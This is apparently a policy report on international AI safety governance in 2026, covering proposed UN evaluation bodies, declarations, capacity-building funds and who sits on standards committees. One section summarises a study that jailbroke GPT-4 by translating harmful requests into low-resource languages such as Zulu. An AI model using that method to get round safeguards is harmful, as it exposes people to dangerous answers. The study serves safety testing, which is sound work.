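The IAEA is an encouraging precedent politically, but less so on access. Its safeguards inspections apply most strictly to states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and the other recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary inspections. A UN evaluation unit would have to examine AI systems from the leading countries, so it would need the United States and China to grant roughly the access that the nuclear powers never gave the IAEA.

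The unit would also need evaluators, which a computing centre doesn't provide. It could recruit some from the British institute, but that would only move scarce people from one public body to another. A modest unit could still be useful. It could explain published test results to governments that have no staff who can interpret them, repeat some of the tests on released models, and ask developers for access for many countries at once.

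At the UN in September 2026, several developing countries asked for a bigger say in AI's future. *The Straits Times' At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future (2026)*, a Reuters report, quotes the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, who told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had too little part in shaping. The prime minister of Belize warned of dependence on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. The General Assembly's chair said that 128 delegations had raised AI in that year's debate, up from five in 2022.

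Accascina's unit could satisfy a government that wants test results, but Wagner was asking for a role in writing the rules. A country could receive a good safety report on every new model and still have no say in which dangers the testers looked for.

Some evidence suggests that the present arrangements leave many countries out. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. The first figure is partly due to the choice of initiatives, which include a statement by the G7's own ministers. The second is harder to dismiss, although most of these initiatives are non-binding and a country may have lost little by not signing.

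### Few experts or many countries

A small drafting group has advantages besides speed. People who have tested frontier models can tell a sound test from one that a developer could easily pass by training for it. A large committee would contain few such people, and they would spend much of their time explaining the basics to the others. Some of what they know is also sensitive, since a precise description of how to test whether a model can help make a weapon might itself help someone make one. Trager and colleagues add that states with less advanced industries may try to use an international body to learn technical secrets, as is believed to have happened at the IAEA.

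Supporters of broad membership can reply that AI models cross borders easily, so a standard that only ten countries follow leaves gaps elsewhere. Import restrictions like those in the certification proposal would put real pressure on other states only if most large markets joined. Countries outside the group also have useful knowledge. The Kenyan evaluator recognises a local payment scam, and a power company in a poor country may know better than anyone in California what happens when its only network engineer is ill. Governments that helped write a rule may also be more willing to spend money on applying it, though this is hard to prove.

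The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. As at ICAO and the IAEA, experienced states have an advantage in designing a difficult test, but much less of an advantage in setting deadlines. They also have little advantage in deciding which harms matter most or what to require of a state with no developers.

Chesterman makes an objection that applies to both. He argues that an institution's design is inseparable from the distribution of power, and that private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. Even a perfectly balanced committee could still depend on a few companies for its facts. He also recalls that when UN members discussed AI at their 2024 Summit of the Future, there was no appetite or money for anything ambitious.

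### The American rejection

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States nevertheless joined 85 other countries in signing the summit's final statement, which contained only voluntary commitments, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. It also signed a declaration with India in favour of a global approach friendly to entrepreneurs. It had refused to sign the previous year's summit statement, warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

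A government can have serious reasons for this position. In a body where each state has one vote, countries with no AI industry could restrict companies that employ none of their people and pay them no taxes. International rules are hard to change once agreed, so a bad one could cause harm for years as the technology changed. A rival might also use a committee to slow American companies. The American government can already examine its own developers' models, so it has less to gain from an international body than almost any other state.

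These arguments are strong against a body that could itself license or forbid models, but weaker against common standards that national regulators apply, as in the certification proposal. American companies would then remain under American supervision, an arrangement the United States has accepted in aviation for decades. American developers could also benefit if one recognised test replaced many national ones.

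The United States has not become much more receptive since February. In September President Trump told the UN that people were greatly exaggerating the risks of AI, which he has also called a "hoax", according to The Straits Times. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined an international AI safety meeting organised by President Macron of France, but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration.

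At home, the administration has been more open to testing. Chesterman notes that cybersecurity concerns had led it to provide for voluntary government examination of frontier models before release, with a classified benchmarking process. The government therefore seems to accept testing if Americans carry it out. The classification would cause an immediate difficulty on a standards committee, because the American experts might know that a proposed test doesn't work and be unable to say why.

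### Two calls for common standards

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to carry out mandatory tests before releasing models and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and to ensure that countries in every region have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain capability levels.

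Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the AI oversight body proposed by Norway and Finland to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal doesn't say how the body would choose its experts. Unusually, it treats access to expertise as part of the safety problem. But a country could get "trusted evaluation" simply by receiving another government's reports.

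The appeal's signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, but no Latin American country. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The appeal therefore lacked the two countries with most of the leading developers and the two governments with the most testing experience.

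France then led its own initiative. On 9 November Macron held an online meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, which produced the Paris Call on AI safety and security. The participants agreed to develop a common framework for assessing risks, with shared technical standards that would make models comparable, according to *Arab 48's مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي (2026)*. They also promised independent evaluations and the publication of non-sensitive results in a uniform format. Publishing results in a uniform format could help governments without evaluators more than a committee seat would, because even a small ministry could compare two models if the reports used the same measures.

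Only six states signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also signed the September appeal. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but did not sign. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, along with four civil society organisations. If the signatories went on to write the common standards themselves, the companies would have most of the expertise.

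The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain offered the expertise of its AI Security Institute, and Japan's prime minister said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation between the British institute and AI Norway, including sharing good practice in testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions joint work on international standards and capacity building. Norway may gain more expertise from this arrangement than from either declaration, but a poorer country with less to offer Britain could struggle to get the same deal.

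### An illustration with 76 seats

As an illustration with invented rules, suppose an AI body has four standards committees of 19 members each, the number of people on ICAO's current list of air navigation commissioners. If ten states supply all the experts and split the 76 seats as evenly as possible, six states have eight seats each, four have seven, and the other 183 UN members have none.

Fewer than ten states may be able to supply qualified experts. Britain and the United States are the two governments that have repeatedly tested models before release, and if the body accepted only their experts, each would have 38 seats.

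With ten states, no country has more than about a tenth of the seats, so an American expert could not force through a text that the other nine opposed. The risk for states outside the ten is that all ten want the same thing, such as a short deadline that only their own regulators can meet.

The table shows how four changes would affect the ten states' power, assuming that a text needs two thirds of the votes to pass. The quotas reserve two seats on each committee for each of four regions (Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Eastern Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean), and states outside the ten fill these seats. The paid experts are five voting members whom the body hires for each committee.

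| Rule | Seats held by the ten states | Votes they need from others to adopt a text |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 76 | None |
| Regional quotas | 44 | 2 on each committee |
| Rotating chairs | 76 | None |
| Paid independent experts | 56 | None |
| Quotas and paid experts together | 24 | 7 on each committee |
| Separate vote by all 193 states | 76 | 119 |

Regional quotas give other states some control but may have little effect on the drafting. The 32 new members could stop the ten from adopting a text alone, since they would hold eight of the 19 votes on each committee. But if they had no technical staff at home, they would mostly react to what the ten wrote. Some governments might also fill their seats with company employees, as several do at Codex.

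Paid experts would change the drafting more. They could work full time, write alternative texts and explain a draft to any delegation that asked. Twenty of them would cost £2.9 million a year if each earned £145,000, the top salary for most staff at Britain's institute. That is less than a twentieth of the institute's budget, though it leaves out computing and other costs. Many of the experts would still come from the same few countries and companies, so the body would need rules on their shareholdings and on how soon they could go back to work for a developer. If ten states controlled the appointments, they could choose experts who agreed with them.

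A chair can decide which text the committee discusses first, who revises it and when to declare consensus. Rotating the chairs among states would spread that influence, but with four chairs and two-year terms, it would take almost a century for each of 193 states to have one turn. Rotating among regions would be more practical. An inexperienced chair might depend heavily on the secretariat or on the delegation that wrote the draft, so it would make sense to appoint an experienced co-chair as well.

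A separate vote would change control the most. If all 193 states voted, a standard would need 129 votes, and 65 states could block it. The ten would still write the text, but they would have to consider what the others could accept. However, a blocked standard would protect nobody, and an approved one would do little if the United States and China ignored it. The vote would work better if the membership could send a draft back with instructions, for instance to allow two more years for compliance. Otherwise, a country that supported the test but could not meet the deadline would have to reject the standard or approve a rule it was certain to break.

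## Programmes that build AI capacity in governments

Most international programmes for AI capacity help people use AI, and some help governments write rules for it. No large programme appears to train officials to test frontier models before release. The United Nations supports a network of 27 centres and has proposed a fund of about $3 billion, but its summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 ended without firm funding commitments. More governments could fairly soon learn to test released models in their own languages. Such testing requires neither a developer's permission nor a large budget.

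"AI capacity" covers very different skills. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays needs staff who can use it. The authority that decides whether hospitals may rely on that software needs legal powers and people who understand the evidence. A government that wants to find out whether a new model can break into computer networks needs evaluators like those at Britain's AISI. A country could get a great deal of help with using medical software and still have nobody qualified to send to a standards committee on frontier AI.

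### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which had more than 250 participants. The organisers excluded military uses of AI and planned no negotiated text, according to Global Issues. At the end, the hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it, they urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung describes it as a political appeal without firm financial commitments, and it is unclear which governments will formally support it.

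UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." He expects countries to use the framework to build their own safety arrangements.

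Accounts of the timetable differ. In the UN's report of the closing press conference, Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on the framework. In the Agence France-Presse version, published in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, he asked them to develop it over the next year. That would be quick, judging by how long the international network of institutes took to produce its first guide. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do most of the work.

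Independent evaluation will probably be the hardest part. A voluntary framework can recommend it, but someone must persuade developers to hand over unreleased models. Before the summit, the UN said it expected Chinese experts to attend and that the United States would send a senior diplomat. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either government.

The two earlier appeals for common standards had gained supporters. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, up from 20 states and the Commission in September. President Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, which began with six states. He wants acceptance of its principles to become a condition of market access, which would give the Call much more force than additional signatures would.

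Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her government to be able to cut off access to a foreign model in an emergency, and to make this a condition of purchase. Her officials would need to know when to do so, and the banks and hospitals that relied on the model would need a backup. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could easily refuse its terms. Shared purchasing rules might help. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a think-tank paper addressed to the G7, recommends minimum requirements that public buyers could use, including the ability to audit a system and move data out of it.

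### Twenty-seven centres and a fund without named donors

The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. A UN advisory body suggested such a network in 2024 to connect centres that could offer training, computing power and data. The number of centres doesn't show what they teach. Some may train civil servants to regulate AI, while others may mainly help universities or new companies. The IAEA's counts of trainees have a similar weakness, though they show how many people were trained.

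Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, to pay for the skills, resources and institutions that countries need to oversee AI. The fund aims to raise about $3 billion in initial pledges, according to Berliner Zeitung, but the summit's declaration names no donors. Pledges may also fall short of the target or arrive late. The Codex Trust Fund, for example, raised less than half of what it sought in its first phase.

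If the AI fund raised $3 billion and divided it equally among the 156 UN members without a known AI safety institute, each would get a one-time sum of about $19 million. That would pay 20 people the British institute's top ordinary salary for roughly five years. But the 156 countries would need 3,120 such people in total, and nobody could find that many today. The fund would first have to spend years training them, and its money would also have to cover computing and data.

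*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a larger proposal, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would reduce the risk of investing in young companies and build infrastructure. The proposal accompanied a declaration that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. In September 2026, a group of 60 developers, governments, charities and others set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own languages, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). Both initiatives would mainly help people build or use AI.

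### Shared computing

Participants at Bridgetown proposed that countries in a region share graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The amount of computing power need not be enormous to help. According to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, a speaker at a panel discussion said that Africa needed 2.5 million GPU hours a year and had access to 5 per cent of that.

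About 285 chips running all year would supply 2.5 million GPU hours, and about 14 would supply the 5 per cent. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU hour, the full amount would cost $7.5 million a year, a small fraction of the proposed global fund. The estimate presumably reflects what African researchers and companies could use now, and demand would grow if they had more. At the same event, Martin Tisné warned against "white elephant" data centres that few people use. Renting would reduce that risk but leave the region dependent on whoever owns the chips.

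Shared chips would help governments test models that anyone can download, but would be much less useful for testing the most advanced closed models, which run on the developer's own computers.

| Programme | What it mainly supports | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UN network of 27 centres | General AI capacity | — |
| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | Skills, resources and institutions to oversee AI | Target of about $3 billion, no donors named |
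| Regional pools of chips | Basic computing power | Proposed, no sum given |
| Language partnership | Using AI in more languages | Promises of expertise and resources from 60 signatories |
| Africa AI Fund | Young companies and infrastructure | $60 billion proposed |

Testing frontier models before release is not a stated purpose of any of the five programmes. The global fund could pay for it, but would have to choose it over many uses that are more popular.

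### Who sits on the UN's scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel is an attempt to gather experts from many countries. Its preliminary report found that few countries can assess frontier models. The panel's members serve for three years, and their job is to review existing research (Danish, 2026, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*). The General Assembly approved the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against and two countries abstaining.

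Eight members of the United Nations' AI panel, a fifth of the total, are from African countries, according to the biographies in *Panel Members*. That is a larger share than African states have of ICAO's Air Navigation Commission. But four of the eight hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. They can advise the panel from there, but professors who work at Princeton and Dalhousie aren't available to staff regulators in Senegal and Nigeria.

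Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each have an employee on the panel. No member's biography lists a job at an AI safety institute. The British member is an expert on children's rights, and the two Americans are university computer scientists. This is a sensible mixture for reviewing research on topics from employment to child safety. A standards committee with the same members would know a lot about AI but probably have little experience testing frontier models for a government.

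### Capacity without a frontier model

The day before the summit, the panel published a brief on capacity building. The brief argues that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A country could adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and well-chosen local data. The panel thinks data has the greatest potential for reuse but currently attracts the least investment. AI systems for specific tasks already have documented benefits in health and farming, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN).

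The panel's claim is convincing about using AI. A country that wants to warn farmers about crop disease does not need to train a model that can also write software and prove theorems. Britain's AISI is evidence that the claim also holds for testing AI.

Adapting an open model also gives a team fairly good practice for evaluating models later. The team has to run the model, write questions for it and compare its answers before and after a change. It may also learn how easily further training can remove a model's safeguards. It would still be far from able to build AISI's 32-step simulation of a network attack, and it would have no experience of negotiating with a developer for access.

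The brief is less convincing on risk. The panel concludes that countries following its advice can "sidestep many AI risks", as long as frontier models have effective guardrails. A country with its own small model for farmers avoids some dependence on foreign companies, but this wouldn't protect its banks if someone abroad used a frontier model to attack them. The country also couldn't check for itself whether the guardrails on that model worked.

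### What tests in local languages can add

The brief repeats the panel's earlier finding that safeguards are weaker in some languages with little digital text. According to UNIN's summary, countries can develop test questions with native speakers to see how models perform in their own languages and conditions. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the panel, said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, but that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations for catching up.

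A committee writing a safety standard needs this kind of evidence. Suppose a draft requires models to refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and one model refuses 98 per cent in English but only 80 per cent in Hausa. The committee would pass the model if it had only the English figure. Once members saw the Hausa figure, they would have to decide which languages a developer must test, since nobody can test all of the world's 7,000 or so. Nigeria or Niger could contribute the Hausa figure and an informed opinion on which languages to require.

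Outsiders can find some of these weaknesses without native speakers. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used automatic translation to put dangerous English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. For 79 per cent of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer from GPT-4, compared with less than 1 per cent for the English originals. GPT-4 is now old, and developers have had three years to respond, but the study suggests a well-funded institute in London could run a basic version of this test for any language with decent translation software.

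Native speakers matter more for judging the answers. They can tell whether a reply in Haitian Creole would help a criminal or is nonsense, and they know slang that a translated English test would miss. They can do this with a public model and a modest budget, without anyone's permission. The results would provide little evidence about whether a model can design a weapon or escape its developer's control. Local testing would therefore let many more states contribute to work on safeguards, but a few would still supply nearly all the evidence on the most dangerous abilities.

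### The new organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in Shanghai in July 2026, a year after China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. The article doesn't list the organisation's members or any courses it plans to run.

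Sam Daws, a former UN official who advises an AI governance programme at Oxford, told the newspaper that the organisation could contribute to training, the adoption of AI and standards for AI in robots and other machines. He also suggested that Chinese universities and think tanks train diplomats from small countries' missions to the UN. Such training could help diplomats follow negotiations on AI, but it would not teach them to test a model. The organisation may choose work other than what he suggested.

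Its potential members have good reasons to be interested. Chinese developers release many capable models that anyone can download for little or no money. A government could adapt these models to its own languages and run them on its own computers, so it could keep using them even if relations with China worsened. Countries that have only been invited to sign declarations may also find a training course in Shanghai more useful than another summit. Daws argues that training works best when recipient governments choose the priorities and international agencies coordinate it.

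Officials who learn one country's approach may later support it on standards committees, even without any pressure to do so. An engineer who has worked only with Chinese robots and software will find a Chinese draft familiar and easy to apply. Chinese experts already lead the ITU's new group on AI in physical machines, one of the subjects on which Daws thinks the Shanghai organisation could help set standards. It would be normal for the same country to train delegates and write the draft they later discuss, but those delegates would also need to hear from its critics.

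### American and European help

American policy raises the same concern more openly. An executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. It aims to spread American technology, standards and governance models worldwide, in keeping with the American testing centre's mandate on standards. A ministry that buys such a package may well get good training with it, but the seller has little reason to teach the buyer how to find the package's faults. Buyers also risk being locked in to a supplier, whatever its nationality. Brookings' *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* warns that this could leave Caribbean countries dependent on foreign systems that don't reflect local priorities.

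Europe has fewer leading models to sell, and more of its influence comes through law. Okolo and Raji discuss the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries. Bills in Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. Critics argue that such rules may not suit countries with different economies and weaker enforcement. A small country that copied the Act in full would need the kind of supervisors that the EU's own AI Office has struggled to hire.

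Governments can borrow selectively from foreign AI policies. The African Union's 2024 strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act, but its list of risks includes environmental damage and threats to African values. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide the same year that has three risk levels and, unlike the Act, no category of unacceptable risk. Similar wording is therefore poor evidence that a donor dictated a policy, and some of the shared ideas may be good ones.

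Programmes that help governments regulate AI often also align them with the donor's rules. ECFR's paper suggests that the G7 work through UN bodies to "align regulatory approaches" and support capacity building in countries with few resources, in line with those countries' own goals. Shared rules could save a small regulator a lot of work, as they do in aviation. But this approach could also let seven rich countries choose the rules that other governments are trained to apply.

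British help has included a workshop for Caribbean parliaments on making laws about AI and overseeing it, rather than testing it. According to CPA UK's *Caribbean AI workshop outcome statements*, participants encouraged each parliament to choose at least one follow-up action and asked British, UN and regional organisations for support.

All of these programmes can reasonably be judged by whether their trainees could find faults in the donor's own products. The testing software that Britain's AISI gives away does well on this test, since a government can use it on British, American or Chinese models. Chinese open models partly pass, because a trained team can examine them without asking the company, but a course that covers only how to install them would not be enough. An American export package would pass if the contract let the buyer run its own tests and publish the results. European help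 with legislation would pass if the recipient could reject parts of the EU's legislative model without losing its funding. Too little information about courses and contracts is currently public to score any donor fairly.

### Ways into standards work

Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation. They argue that these countries should help start international frameworks rather than just attend on the sidelines or sign finished texts. Governments have already tried several of the routes Okolo and Raji describe.

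| Route | Has anyone tried it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A common regional policy | Yes, the African Union and ASEAN | Non-binding texts adapted to each region |
| Regional summits | Yes, in Chile in 2023, Uruguay in 2024 and Rwanda in 2025 | Joint declarations in Chile and Rwanda |
| A permanent regional council | Proposed for Latin America in 2023 | — |
| Joining treaty negotiations | Yes, five Latin American states at the Council of Europe | None of the five had signed by July 2025 |
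| Accepting principles that others wrote | Yes, for example Brazil and Egypt with the OECD's | Support for the text, but no part in its first draft |

None of these routes places an engineer on a technical committee. The "standards bodies" that Okolo and Raji review produced broad ethical principles, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. A delegate can learn from a regional declaration what neighbouring countries want, but not whether a test for hacking ability is any good. The ITU's fellowships and training in writing proposals come closer to what a technical committee requires, though the ITU has not published evidence of how much standards text they have changed.

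Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This is hard to take literally, because all UN members could join the General Assembly's debates on its AI resolutions in 2024. He may have meant the smaller meetings where governments have done more of the detailed work. Danish wants the scientific panel to support funding for developing countries to participate in such meetings. However, there would not be enough travel money for each of them to attend every AI forum.

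Pooling experts across states would be cheaper. Ramlal (2026), in a report for a Caribbean task force on AI, proposes regional oversight bodies that would bring together regulatory talent no single state can afford. He notes that the Caribbean Community is the only comparable group of states without a common text on AI. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union's related *CCAITF Draft Interim Report* (2025) also recommends model laws, shared standards for audits and purchasing, and regional computing facilities. ASEAN has gone further with an AI Safety Network, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* presents as an example of smaller states shaping AI safety.

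A Caribbean body with ten specialists could test public models in several creoles, negotiate purchase terms for the whole region and send the same two people to a standards committee for years. Its member governments would have to agree on what those two should say there. They would also have to keep paying for the body after the first grant ended, which some regional aviation projects failed to do.
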